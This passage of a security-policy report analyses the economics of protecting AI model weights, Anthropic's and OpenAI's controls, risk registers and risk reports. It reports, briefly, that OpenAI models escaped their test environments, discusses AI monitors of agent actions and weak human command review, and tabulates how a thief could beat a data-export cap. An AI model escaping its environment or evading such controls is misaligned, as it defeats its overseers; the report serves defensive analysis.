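even the first attempt costs more than the attacker can expect to gain, and the attacks stop. Most of the benefit therefore comes at the end, the opposite of what Gordon and Loeb assumed. Ebel and Mitra also found that a small change in the company's initial vulnerability can cause a sudden jump in the best amount to spend.

For a state that valued the same weights at $100 billion, the threshold would be 0.01 per cent. A developer that had no hope of reaching it would gain little by spending money on the attempt, and might sensibly concentrate on weaker attackers. This economic argument for accepting the risk from states holds even if a state values the model highly. But it weakens if attacks become cheaper, perhaps because AI models do more of the work, since the threshold then falls for every attacker, including the criminals whom the developer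 thought it had deterred.

Real attackers are less predictable than this. A state may want the weights for reasons that can't be valued in money, and a failed attempt may alert the defenders and make the next one harder. Developers can also raise the attacker's costs instead of lowering the chance of success, for example by forcing the attacker to use a valuable undisclosed software flaw. Willemson noted that the original model of security spending leaves out this benefit.

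Attacks may also come in bursts, so a budget based on an average year could be too small during a burst. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) extends the Gordon-Loeb model to this case by dropping its assumptions of a single period and constant conditions.

### Rare disasters and missing records

An average can depend almost entirely on events that hardly ever happen. Suppose that 99 out of 100 thefts of a model would cost the world $1 billion each, but one in 100 would help someone cause a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The average loss per theft is

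0.99 × $1 billion + 0.01 × $1,000 billion = $10.99 billion.

The catastrophe accounts for 91 per cent of that figure. If its chance is one in 1,000, the average falls to about $2 billion. A disagreement about a probability that nobody can measure could therefore greatly reduce the justified security budget.

Gordon and Loeb deliberately left catastrophic losses and the protection of national assets out of their model. They assumed that the company is risk-neutral, so it cares only about average losses, and wrote that this assumption becomes unrealistic when a loss could be catastrophic. A company that wanted to avoid disaster would spend more than the model's optimal amount, and how much more would depend on how averse it was to risk.

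The chance of theft is almost as hard to estimate as the damage. Insurers can work out the risk of house fires because many houses burn down. No comparable public record exists for model weights, and a few years without a known theft would prove little. Suppose that five developers had each gone four years without a theft, which makes 20 developer-years. If the true chance were 14 per cent a year, a record that good would still occur about one time in 20:

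0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05.

This assumes that the developers would have noticed a theft and that the risk stayed the same for four years, although the models became far more valuable in that time.

RAND's scores don't measure the chance of losing the weights. Gordon and Loeb conceded that there was no simple way to find the probabilities in their model, and there is little public data on weight theft, so developers have to rely heavily on judgement.

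### What simulation adds

Some companies handle this uncertainty by estimating ranges instead of single numbers. The best-known method is Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR). Analysts break the risk into parts, such as how often someone attacks, how often an attack succeeds, what the company would lose immediately, and what it might later lose through lawsuits or departing customers. They give each part a range and a most likely value. A computer then picks a random value for each part, calculates the year's loss, and repeats this thousands of times.

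The result is a picture of many possible years. Take a 10 per cent yearly chance of theft and the earlier mix of ordinary thefts and catastrophes. In 10,000 simulated years, a developer would see roughly this:

| Loss to the world in a year | Number of simulated years |
|---|---|
| None | 9,000 |
| $1 billion | 990 |
| $1 trillion | 10 |

The average loss is about $1.1 billion a year, but none of the 10,000 years has a loss close to that. Executives who saw only the average might treat the risk as a regular expense. The table shows that they would most likely lose nothing, with one chance in 1,000 of a catastrophe, and they can ask whether that is within the company's risk appetite. Breaking the risk into parts also helps people find where they disagree. Two analysts whose totals differ tenfold may find that they disagree only about how often states attack.

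Simulation can't improve the estimates that go into it. The ten catastrophic years appear only because someone assumed that one theft in 100 ends that way. If they had assumed one in 1,000, the table would show a single catastrophic year and look just as precise. Simulating more years would reduce random noise without adding information about the real world. Analysts also have to decide whether to include harm to outsiders and whether attackers will adapt. If they leave these out, the result has the same flaws as the simple multiplication but looks more convincing.

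A developer can still use a simulation to see which guesses matter. If a control is worth buying across the whole plausible range of estimates, nobody needs to settle on an exact figure. If the answer changes when the estimated chance of catastrophe rises from 0.1 to 1 per cent, executives know that the decision depends almost entirely on how likely they think a catastrophe is.

### Costs that a security budget misses

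A developer's budget includes equipment and security staff, but usually not the time that other employees lose to security measures. Brianna Rosen, a former US National Security Council official who has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic, said that isolated systems, tighter control of suppliers and restricted staff access are necessary improvements. According to Free Press Journal, these measures could slow model development.

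*Implications of the AI Security Gap*, an opinion piece by an employee of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that security strong enough to stop state attackers would hinder research. Researchers would have to wait for approval to run some experiments and couldn't run others, because the results might reveal too much about the weights. They would have fewer colleagues to discuss ideas with and would see less of other teams' work. They also couldn't freely use the newest models as assistants, which would matter more as the models got better at research.

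The writer expects security to hinder safety research at least as much as other research, because most safety research involves experimenting on the most powerful models. If so, people outside the company also bear part of the burden. The writer still argues that companies should accept the slowdown, given the harm their technology might cause, and gives reasons to expect it but does not measure its size.

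Even a small slowdown could outweigh everything else in the calculation. Take the first row of the earlier table, where $19 million of controls reduces the chance of theft from 10 to 0.7 per cent. This saves the developer about $93 million. Now suppose that the developer spends $10 billion a year on research and the controls waste 1 per cent of it. The real cost is

$19 million + 0.01 × $10 billion = $119 million,

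so the developer loses money on controls that looked like a bargain. Counting all $21 billion of possible damage, the same controls prevent nearly $2 billion of expected loss. The harder it is to protect the weights without disturbing researchers, the further the developer's interests move from the public's.

Responding to an alarm can also be expensive. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), points out that stopping an attack may mean stopping the computers, which wastes computing time. If a cluster costs $5 million a day, shutting it down for a four-day investigation costs $20 million, even if nobody has broken in. The security team may hesitate to shut the cluster down, which could give an intruder more time. FAI adds that monitoring methods that work in ordinary offices may not cope with the amount of data moving through an AI cluster.

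Timing also affects the price. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that building security into a data centre from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and sometimes the only option. Suppose extra shielding costs $200 million during construction and $1 billion afterwards. The developer should include it if the chance of needing it is more than 20 per cent, even before counting the cost of closing the site to add it later. A company that waits until it has a dangerous model to decide may find strong protection too expensive to justify.

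### What the security levels cost

Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. That figure covers entire facilities, including buildings and computers that a developer would need anyway. The cost of the added security would be the difference in cost between an SL5 data centre and an ordinary one of the same size.

For SL3, the clearest figures describe effort instead of money. One guide is the 5.2 per cent of employees whom Anthropic had working on security or related tasks when it activated its somewhat narrower ASL-3 standard. At an imaginary developer with 5,000 employees who cost $500,000 each, the same share would come to

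0.052 × 5,000 × $500,000 = $130 million a year.

This is a rough estimate of what a whole security department costs, not just SL3, and it excludes equipment and lost research time. SL4 would cost more because it needs specialised hardware.

Working backwards from such a figure shows what a developer would have to believe to justify it. If the 37 per cent limit holds, spending $130 million makes financial sense only if the expected loss without it is at least

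$130 million × 2.718 ≈ $353 million a year.

If the chance of theft is 10 per cent, the developer would have to lose about $3.5 billion from a stolen model for protection to be worth its price. A loss that large is plausible for a company whose lead over its competitors is worth many billions.

SL5 is harder to justify this way. If its additional security cost $3 billion a year, then at the same 10 per cent chance, a theft would have to cost the developer at least $30 billion to justify the spending, or about $82 billion if the 37 per cent limit applied. Few companies could expect to lose that much to a single theft, though the public might. In 2024, RAND wrote that if models improved rapidly, sufficient security would require far more investment than companies seemed likely to make. Nevo concluded that the US government should own the SL5 sites and run them in partnership with private companies.

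## How do security leaders argue for controls that slow people down?

Even when the spending model shows that a control is worth its price, someone has to persuade researchers and executives to put up with it. That person is usually the chief information security officer (CISO). CISOs often argue that security enables the business, meaning that a control lets the company do something valuable that it otherwise couldn't. For example, a bank can offer online accounts only because customers trust its login system.

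Security leaders at AI developers argue that controls may win government and corporate customers, satisfy auditors, permit the release of a stronger model, or let researchers work without asking permission each time. A company can test each claim by asking what it would have to give up if it removed the control.

### Customers, auditors and releases

Dane Stuckey, former security chief of the data analytics company Palantir, became OpenAI's chief information security officer (CISO) in October 2024. In a post about the move, quoted in SecurityWeek's *Dane Stuckey Joins OpenAI as CISO*, he wrote that high standards of compliance, trust and security would protect hundreds of millions of users and help "democratic institutions" benefit from AI.

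Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy CISO, addresses the people who approve purchases. Anthropic's *Secure the Advantage*, which announces his talk for other security chiefs, describes CISOs who have to approve uses of AI agents that didn't exist six months earlier. His example is Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product that lets a customer restrict an agent's access and network traffic, monitor its activity, and decide how quickly to introduce it. If the customer's CISO can veto the purchase, the sale may depend on these controls.

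Anthropic has also advertised for an executive, ideally a former CISO, to advise customers' security chiefs and connect their priorities with its product and sales teams. Candidates need a record of turning security strategy into "measurable business outcomes". The advert distinguishes this role from that of an internal CISO, so the person who makes the commercial case for security may not be the person who protects the weights.

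The argument about customers is strongest when the customers are governments. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic described Claude Gov, a version of its models for national security work that runs on Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds. Every user needs a security clearance and must work from an accredited network. Without those controls, Anthropic could not serve these customers.

Customers mainly want protection for their own data. A bank whose records stay private may lose nothing if someone copies the model's weights. Customer demand therefore helps justify controls that protect both, such as limiting how many accounts can access sensitive systems, but gives a developer much less reason to adopt a control that protects only the weights.

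An ordinary audit can save a company from answering the same questions for every customer, but it is similarly limited as evidence that model weights are safe. Anthropic wrote that it had tried to align its security broadly with SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001 for managing information security, and ISO 42001 for managing AI. In a SOC 2 Type 2 audit, an outside auditor examines whether a company's controls worked over a period of time. Anthropic had to go beyond these frameworks to address threats to model weights.

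The argument that security controls make releases possible depends on the developer's own rules. Anthropic advertised for a manager to run security programmes that "enable" it to meet the commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy while it grows rapidly. That description was close to literally true in May 2025. Crouse (2025) reported in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* that the ASL-3 protection for Claude Opus 4 included restrictions on outbound network traffic. If the security team had not been ready, Anthropic would have had to delay the model or release it without that precaution.

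In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Its security team can still argue that a release would be unwise without a particular control, but it can no longer make the stronger argument that the policy forbids the release.

Weak security can also stop work that is already under way. In August 2026, Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that the company was introducing new security protocols after the attack on Hugging Face. Suppose that controls slow training by 1 per cent all year:

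365 days × 0.01 = 3.65 days.

The controls would make up for the lost time if they prevented one two-week pause about every four years. This is a better argument to give researchers than a promise that security won't slow them down.

### Letting researchers work without asking

In a job advert, OpenAI lists "enabling researchers" among its security team's principles. A security team can do this by putting a secure boundary around researchers' work and letting them do what they like inside it. Requiring them to ask before each risky step takes longer and can be less safe.

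Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, usually asks users to approve commands that aren't on a list of permitted ones. Anthropic found that this review appeared weak even against simple attempts to make a malicious command look relevant to the user's request. Users had probably become careless because reviews almost never found anything malicious. Most users had also set the tool to approve code changes and simple commands automatically.

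Anthropic added an AI supervisor that checks a sample of the agent's actions afterwards, so nobody has to wait. In a test on 187 artificial examples of subtle attacks, it caught 91 per cent. Checking afterwards suits mistakes that the company can reverse, but irreversible actions, such as sending weights outside the company, still need a control that can stop them beforehand.

In *The AI Security Landscape*, Chris Meserole (2026) gave the US Congress an example of how to choose a control. He runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. An attacker is more likely to steal private data through an agent that can read the data, take in untrusted content, and communicate with the outside world. Meserole suggested that in higher-risk uses, no single agent should have all three abilities. If the company blocks outside communication,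 an agent can work with private code and untrusted documents with less supervision. He acknowledged that tighter limits also make agents less useful.

### Anthropic's ten controls

The enabling argument is a reason to choose controls that stop a thief but rarely interrupt anyone else. Most of the ten controls that Anthropic described in February 2026 fit this pattern. Anthropic did not report the delays they cause, so the last column of the table is an inference from how each control works.

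| Control | What it does | When it slows people down |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on outgoing data | Cap the speed of transfers out of sensitive environments | When someone has to send a large file outside |
| Approval by a second person | Requires a colleague's consent for access to weights and other sensitive resources | At every request |
| Approved software only | Stops all other programs from running on employees' devices | When someone needs a new tool |
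| Hardware security keys | Prevent a fake login page from capturing a usable login | Briefly at login, and longer if someone loses a key |
| Approved devices only | Keep other devices from logging in to systems that contain weights | When a laptop breaks |
| Cloud storage restrictions | Prevent anyone from saving weights outside the protected area | When a team sets up new storage |
| Short sessions | Make privileged cloud accounts log in again every hour | Every hour |
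| Separate networks | Make it harder for an intruder to move from a less sensitive system to a more sensitive one | When a project needs systems on both sides |
| Central monitoring | Collects activity records and flags unusual behaviour | When staff have to explain a false alarm |
| Network location checks | Reject sensitive operations from outside approved networks, even with valid credentials | When someone works from another network |

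Seven of these controls mainly affect people who do something unusual. Hourly logins affect privileged users all day, but if each takes 20 seconds, they take less than three minutes of an eight-hour day. Software restrictions probably annoy engineers, who often try new tools, more than they annoy office staff. Approval by a second person is the most intrusive control because each request interrupts two people.

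### The limit on outgoing data

Anthropic did not give the speed limit in its report. At an illustrative limit of 100 kilobytes a second, slightly slower than the one-megabit cap in the earlier SL4 example, copying two terabytes of weights would take about 231 days.

Researchers would hardly notice this cap if it applied only to traffic leaving the protected environment. The processors that train a model exchange enormous amounts of data, but nearly all of it stays inside the cluster. Researchers mostly need to see text, charts and error messages on their screens. A 300,000-byte document would get through in three seconds.

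A thief can shorten the 231 days by making the file smaller or by using a second route out of the network. Storing each parameter in one byte instead of two halves the file's size, and using half a byte quarters it, though this usually makes the model somewhat worse. The table is based on a 2 per cent chance that the security team notices the theft on each day it continues.

| What the thief does | Time to copy the weights | Chance that the team notices in time |
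|---|---|---|
| Copies the full file through one capped route | 231 days | 99% |
| Halves the file, or finds a second capped route | 116 days | 90% |
| Does both, or cuts the file to a quarter | 58 days | 69% |
| Finds an uncapped one-gigabit route for the full file | 4.4 hours | 0.4% |

Compression weakens the cap, but one forgotten fast connection makes it almost useless. The cap also has to apply to the whole environment, because if 100 machines could each send 100 kilobytes a second, a thief who controlled all of them would need only 2.3 days to steal the weights. The cap does little unless someone is watching for theft, since a thief who goes unnoticed eventually succeeds.

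Some of the other controls make the cap more effective. If a thief steals a login session that lasts an hour, the cap limits them to 360 megabytes, or 0.018 per cent of the file, before they have to get past the login again.

A developer can't cap every route so tightly, because it has to deliver finished models to the cloud companies that host them. Researchers occasionally need exceptions too. Sending a 50-gigabyte dataset to an outside partner would take nearly six days under the cap, so a researcher would ask for a faster connection. Each exception gives a thief another target, and if people need exceptions every week, the cap is no longer a minor inconvenience.

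By August 2026, Anthropic had gone further and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. OpenAI had reportedly adopted a similar rule a year earlier, with additional approval required for outside connections, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI is reportedly upping security following rumored foreign threats*. Blocking traffic by default closes outgoing routes that people have forgotten about, but it also means someone has to approve each legitimate one.

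### The price of a second opinion

Anthropic's rule that a colleague must approve access to weights makes it harder for a thief to succeed with one stolen account. The cost is mostly waiting. If staff make 200 requests a week and wait half an hour each time, the total is

200 × 0.5 hours = 100 hours a week.

Some of that time isn't lost, because people can do other work while they wait for approval. But some waits are much longer than the average, and someone who asks late in the evening may wait until morning. If a fault has stopped a cluster that costs $5 million a day, a half-hour wait costs about $104,000. The company therefore needs either approvers on call or an emergency procedure that skips approval, which a thief could exploit by faking an emergency.

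Requiring a second person's approval doesn't stop every attack. An attacker might control two accounts, or an insider might have an accomplice. More often, perhaps, the approver doesn't look closely. Approvers who check carefully might refuse 80 per cent of malicious requests, but those who glance at the name and click might refuse only 5 per cent, and honest staff wait just as long in both cases.

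Evidence from other checks suggests that careless approval is a danger. Besides the problem with Claude Code, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes human reviewers who dismissed warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms, so some of those environments stayed in use too long. A colleague who has just approved 20 routine requests may treat the next one the same way.

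The best remedy is to reduce the number of requests, since most work with a model doesn't require full access to its weights. If better tools let researchers run and study a model without opening the weights file, and requests fall from 200 to 20 a week, the total weekly wait drops from 100 hours to ten. Approvers also have more time to examine each request, so security improves along with speed. Engineers must first spend time building the tools.

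### Handing the extra work to AI

Finding and fixing flaws also takes engineers away from other projects. In *The Defender's Window*, published in August 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued that companies had to fix their flaws before attackers found them with AI. He wanted tools that caught real flaws before the code went into use and shortened the time between finding a problem and safely fixing it, not tools that only produced more warnings for people to check. He wrote that AI already sorted almost all of OpenAI's initial security alerts before a person saw them.

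OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* reports results from a company-wide search for flaws. AI agents identified 37 per cent of the findings as duplicates. They could reproduce 19.5 per cent of findings on running software, and the false-alarm rate after that test was 0.81 per cent. OpenAI had to reverse only 0.53 per cent of the fixes. The sorting matters because engineers learn to ignore long lists of doubtful warnings.

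These are OpenAI's own figures, and the company sells the tools it recommends. Google has also reported useful results from automation. Meserole cited an August 2025 post in which Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president for security, announced the first 20 software flaws Google had reported with the help of its AI system Big Sleep.

Automation reduces the burden of security when that burden is checking and repairing, but it helps much less when the restriction itself provides the protection. For example, a researcher who isn't allowed to read another team's code still can't read it when an AI fixes bugs faster.

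### Years of warnings at OpenAI

Reports about OpenAI suggest that its executives needed a lot of persuading about security, which would be rare if security clearly helped the business. In early November 2026, after the company had disclosed that a listening device was found in an executive conference room, NDTV carried a Reuters investigation based partly on five unnamed people familiar with OpenAI's practices. They said that staff had been raising security concerns with top leaders and the board since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Some employees concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors.

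One complaint was that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository. Anyone with access could read the details of many sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. This makes it easy to reuse colleagues' code, but it also means an intruder or a spy among the staff can learn a great deal from one account. The repository's size and complexity may once have offered some protection, but AI agents can now search it.

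Three people also said that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of internal tools, including the isolated environments in which researchers test new models. Employees often modified these tools and didn't always check the changes for security problems. Giving researchers freedom inside a boundary works only if they can't accidentally weaken the boundary.

Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, contradicted the enabling argument when he wrote on X that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because competition is so intense. His post is one former employee's opinion about the industry and doesn't show how OpenAI made any particular decision.

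The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) describes emails, seen by its reporters, in which two employees warned executives that OpenAI was not adequately monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives answered that the tests had to go as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said that OpenAI added no security measures in response. Months later, its models escaped from their test environments. The emails are stronger evidence than recollection alone, but they can't prove that more monitoring would have prevented the escape.

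Employees told The New York Times that Brockman and Stuckey made many of the day-to-day security decisions. Brockman's later appeal for urgent security work is more significant because he was one of the people who could have ordered it earlier. In his August post, he acknowledged that OpenAI had underestimated what its models could do in real cyberattacks.

OpenAI disputed parts of the criticism. Its spokesperson Elana Widmann told Reuters that the company was one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invested heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. She said that its recent actions showed the security programme "identifying risks and responding decisively". OpenAI added that it kept much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, that the shared repository did not contain model weights, and that it now reviewed internal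 tools regularly.

The points about repositories and weights suggest a limit on how much an intruder could have taken, but they don't show whether leaders chose speed when employees asked for stronger controls. A company can spend heavily on security and still reject measures that would delay a release.

Security can also be a reason to move fast. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly was the need for defences against other AI. Pachocki warned that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness". Better models can help find flaws, but a team that cuts corners while building them adds to the risk immediately and gets the defensive benefit only later.

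### Moving engineers to security

In August 2026, Thibault Sottiaux, a senior OpenAI executive who oversees product development, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to work on its security infrastructure. That figure comes from one of Reuters' unnamed sources. OpenAI says more than 250 people from its security, product and research teams worked on its search for flaws, putting it ahead of everything except critical business operations. They closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. The two accounts may describe overlapping efforts, so their numbers can't be added together.

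Fixing 53 serious issues in a day suggests that lack of attention had been a larger obstacle than technical difficulty. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* reported that OpenAI announced plans on 3 November for another security sprint. OpenAI also more than quadrupled its rewards to outsiders who report critical flaws.

On 31 August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that in early April it had begun temporarily moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers moved from model training to safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before it could return to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

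If the engineers cost $500,000 a year each and the work took three months, their time alone was worth

150 × $500,000 × 0.25 = $18.75 million.

The delayed features and research could easily have cost more. Anthropic justified the work by explaining that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. It had built a model valuable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and its staff were using AI agents on a scale older controls weren't designed for. This argument is about avoiding loss, so it doesn't depend on anyone working faster.

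The criteria for returning to normal work gave teams a reason to finish and made it harder for managers to end the effort early. But a temporary reassignment mainly clears a backlog. New code and new agents bring new weaknesses, so a company that doesn't keep enough people on security afterward may soon need another emergency effort.

### When a control is simply a cost

The argument that a control enables the business holds when the company would lose a specific opportunity without it. For example, Claude Gov needs accredited networks, and a strict release policy can make security a condition of launching a model. The argument also holds when a control replaces something slower, such as when a well-guarded test environment removes the need for dozens of permission requests. In each case, the CISO should be able to name the contract, the release or the hours saved.

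The argument is much weaker for a control such as dividing a shared code repository. Researchers would lose access to useful work, and customers would see no improvement in the product. The company might keep its methods secret for longer, but it could never be sure that a spy would otherwise have stolen them. The same problem is greater for protection against state attackers, because much of the benefit goes to people who aren't customers.

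Describing controls that slow people down as business enablers can backfire. If a CISO promises that a control won't slow anyone down and it then delays a launch, executives have a reason to remove it. They may also learn to reject any control without a commercial benefit, including those that protect people outside the company. It is better to acknowledge the delay from the start and estimate both its length and the harm the control might prevent.

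Someone with authority over both security and the release date then has to decide whether to accept the delay. A CISO can recommend delaying a release by a month, but usually can't decide on the company's behalf to give up a month's revenue or a research lead. If executives choose the earlier date, they are accepting the risk that the control would have reduced, even if they call it a scheduling decision.

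## How is residual risk recorded, and who approves it?

Security managers use a risk register to keep track of residual risk. Each risk has its own entry, which records what could happen, what the company does about it, how much risk remains, and who agreed to accept it. Without the register, an executive who chooses an early release over a stronger control may never write down that the company has taken on more risk.

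ISO/IEC 27001, the international security standard that Anthropic has tried to align its work with, requires risk owners to approve the plan for treating their risks and to accept whatever risk remains. A security team can advise the owners but can't accept the risk for them, so the people whose work creates a risk can't later claim they didn't know about it.

### An entry for insider theft

The table shows an invented register entry for the theft of model weights by an employee.

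| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scenario | An engineer with authorised access copies the newest model's weights and sells them |
| Inherent risk | 2 per cent a year; $3 billion loss to the company; possible mass casualties if a terrorist group buys the copy |
| Controls | A colleague approves each access; a cap on outgoing data, with alarms |
| Evidence | Both controls stopped a simulated theft on 10 November 2026, and both run on all 14 clusters that hold the weights |
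| Residual risk | 0.4 per cent a year, which the company's scale calls "moderate" |
| Owner | Head of research infrastructure |
| Approver | Chief executive, advised by the CISO |
| Decision | Accept, because stricter separation would delay training by a month |
| Expiry date | 31 March 2027 |
| Reopens early if | More than 60 people can request access, a control stops running on any cluster, or a new model crosses a capability threshold |

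The company assumes that a colleague's approval stops six thefts in ten and that the cap stops half of the rest:

2% × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4 per cent a year.

Multiplying this by $3 billion gives an expected loss of $12 million a year. That figure excludes harm to outsiders, which could be catastrophic. Nobody has a reliable figure for that harm, so the entry describes it in words.

The head of infrastructure owns the risk because her team grants access. In this company, she may accept expected losses of up to $5 million. The expected loss here is higher, so the chief executive decides. When the acceptance expires, someone has to decide again. Without an expiry date, an acceptance meant for one model could also cover much more dangerous later models.

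A company could easily leave out the evidence row, since it may list a control simply because it has bought or designed one. If the approval software were missing from some clusters, the risk there would be

2% × 0.5 = 1 per cent a year,

or two and a half times the figure in the register, and nobody reading the entry would know.

### Permission to operate

Recording a risk in a risk register doesn't prevent the system from being used, so a system can run for months before anyone signs its entry. The US federal government avoids this by requiring a signature before a system goes into use.

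NIST's Risk Management Framework describes how to record and approve residual risk. The team responsible for the system writes a security plan listing its controls. An assessor tests whether the controls are in place and working. The team also lists the weaknesses it hasn't fixed, with dates for fixing them. A senior official, called the authorising official, reads all this and decides whether the remaining risk to the agency, other organisations, individuals and the nation is acceptable. If it is, the official signs an authorisation to operate, which may come with conditions and an end date. Otherwise, the system isn't allowed to run.

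The authorising official has to be a government employee, even if a contractor runs the system. These officials are often responsible for the work the system supports, so they may be tempted to approve the system. But they see test results before deciding, and they are personally accountable for the decision. An AI developer that copied this model would not load new weights onto a cluster until a named executive had read the test results for that cluster.

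### What Anthropic publishes

In October 2024, Anthropic described non-binding plans for an Executive Risk Council that would oversee its security programmes, using a risk-based approach aligned with ISO 27001. The public sees risk reports but not the internal records such a council would use.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires each risk report to describe, for each threat, how the harm could happen, what Anthropic's models can do and which controls it has, and then to rate the remaining risk. The report must also explain any significant changes to the controls since the previous report. Anthropic promises to keep using the controls a report describes or to disclose any departure from them.

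| Threat | Rating in February 2026 | Rating in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by a model | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research | Very low | Low, with less confidence |
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| New chemical or biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

In August, Anthropic renamed the first threat "misalignment in high-stakes settings". The February report rated the second threat, automated research, as very low, but *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the security blogger's commentary, said the rating had stayed at low. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of that section of the February report and expected Anthropic to update the public one, which may explain the difference.

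Theft of model weights is not one of the four threats. Weight security appears in the reports as a control that helps keep dangerous models away from weapons makers, so it has no rating of its own to compare with the 0.4 per cent in the invented entry. Cyberattacks are not among the four threats either, although Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework.

The closest thing to a published acceptance of the risk of insider theft is a paragraph in the policy's list of changes. In it, Anthropic explains why, in May 2025, it excluded employees with access to the weights from the threats its ASL-3 standard covers. Anthropic wrote that relatively few employees might be capable of stealing a model, so they did not significantly affect the risk. It thought large numbers of people were more likely to gain unguarded use of a model by bypassing its filters than through theft. The paragraph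 gives a scenario, a reason and a date, but no owner, expiry date or event that would reopen the decision. The regular risk reports partly make up for this, because Anthropic has to describe its security again every three to six months.

### Marginal risk, benefits and plans

In February, Anthropic considered both the marginal risk and the industry-wide risk of each threat. The industry-wide risk is what the world would face if every developer had similar models and practices. If ten developers' models each added 0.01 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, the total would be about 0.1 points. A company could honestly call its own contribution very low and still think the industry's total was too high.

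Anthropic then weighs the risks against the benefits. In February, it concluded that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test" because the work kept the company in a position to prioritize especially beneficial uses of AI, make safety practices practical for others to adopt, and inform the world about AI. It reached the same conclusion in August.

This is a bigger claim than a normal risk acceptance because Anthropic judges that society as a whole benefits on balance, while the chief executive in the invented entry only decides that a risk is within the company's limits. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, saw some merit in several of the claimed benefits but wrote that Anthropic obviously could not be objective about them. The benefits are also hard to check now because they depend heavily on what Anthropic later does with its position.

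Anthropic sets out its planned improvements in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which covers security, model behaviour, safeguards against misuse, and policy. The roadmap has a similar purpose to the federal list of unrepaired weaknesses. All full-time staff receive it, and the public gets a redacted version. Anthropic can change the goals, but says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it can't meet it.

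By April 2026, Anthropic had met two of the goals by launching its security research projects and finishing an internal report on how different rules for keeping data could improve its safeguards. It then set more detailed goals for the projects. In an ordinary risk register, starting a project or finishing a report would not be a reason to lower a residual risk.

### What the public cannot read

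Anthropic may redact a risk report to comply with the law, protect its intellectual property, protect public safety or preserve someone's privacy. Since July 2026, it has had to disclose that each redaction exists and try to give a brief reason.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* lists ten controls for protecting model weights but redacts caveats to six of them, without identifying which six. A caveat might be minor, or it might reveal that a control covers only half the company's clusters, so outsiders can't work out the residual risk from the list. The redactions are reasonable, because publishing the caveats could help a thief.

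Employees can catch errors in these reports that the public can't. For its pilot report, Anthropic (2025) showed the redacted text to its technical employees, an internal review team and METR, and asked the last two whether the redactions were appropriate. Its policy later gave all staff with regular clearance the full reports. In July 2026, Anthropic reduced this to at least 200 employees, with the others receiving a version with minimal redactions, because it said some information had become too sensitive to share widely in a growing company. This protects secrets better, but fewer employees can now notice when a control they know is broken is listed as working.

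### Who signs at Anthropic

Anthropic's internal experts draft a risk report, and colleagues look for gaps and weak reasoning. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments as well. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is good enough and what it means for the company's plans.

The two executives then send their decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who have no financial stake in Anthropic and help choose its board. The board and the trust have to approve the report only if marginal risk plays a major role in the decision to go ahead.

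The Responsible Scaling Officer's other duties include approving the development and release of models, proposing changes to the policy, interpreting it, and receiving complaints that the company has broken it. An employee who thinks the officer has misread the policy therefore needs someone else to complain to, and Anthropic offers at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If a complaint concerns the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board also gets an update on complaints every three months.

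Decisions about internal use take less time than decisions about public release. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed Model 2, which was more capable than its best released model. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company intended to keep it internal. By thezvi's account, the review before staff used such a model was much shorter than a review before public release, and consisted mostly of discussions among senior people. Most of the evidence came from earlier versions of the model. As a precaution, Anthropic first allowed Model 2 only in places with better controls.

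A short review followed by limited use is sensible if the company can't learn enough without trying the model. But the weights already exist by then, and they may be the company's most valuable. A federal official in the same position could sign a temporary authorisation that ends with the trial.

### How low is "very low"?

Each of Anthropic's risk ratings uses a word or two to summarize the likelihood of a harm, its size and the strength of the controls. thezvi wrote that there seemed to be no strict definition of "very low", "low" or "medium", and that he was inclined to call the risk from misaligned models medium. Without a definition, neither he nor Anthropic can show that the other's rating is wrong.

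Nobody can convert Anthropic's measurements directly into a rating. In one trial, people had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those who could use only the internet scored 25 per cent, and those who could also use Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63 per cent. This 2.53-fold improvement was just below the 2.8-fold threshold Anthropic had set for ASL-3 protection. Anthropic hadn't repeated the trial for the newer Claude Opus 4.6, so in February it relied on the earlier results to assess that model. Anthropic acknowledged that it was hard to infer from test results how much a model would really help someone carry out a complex project over months.

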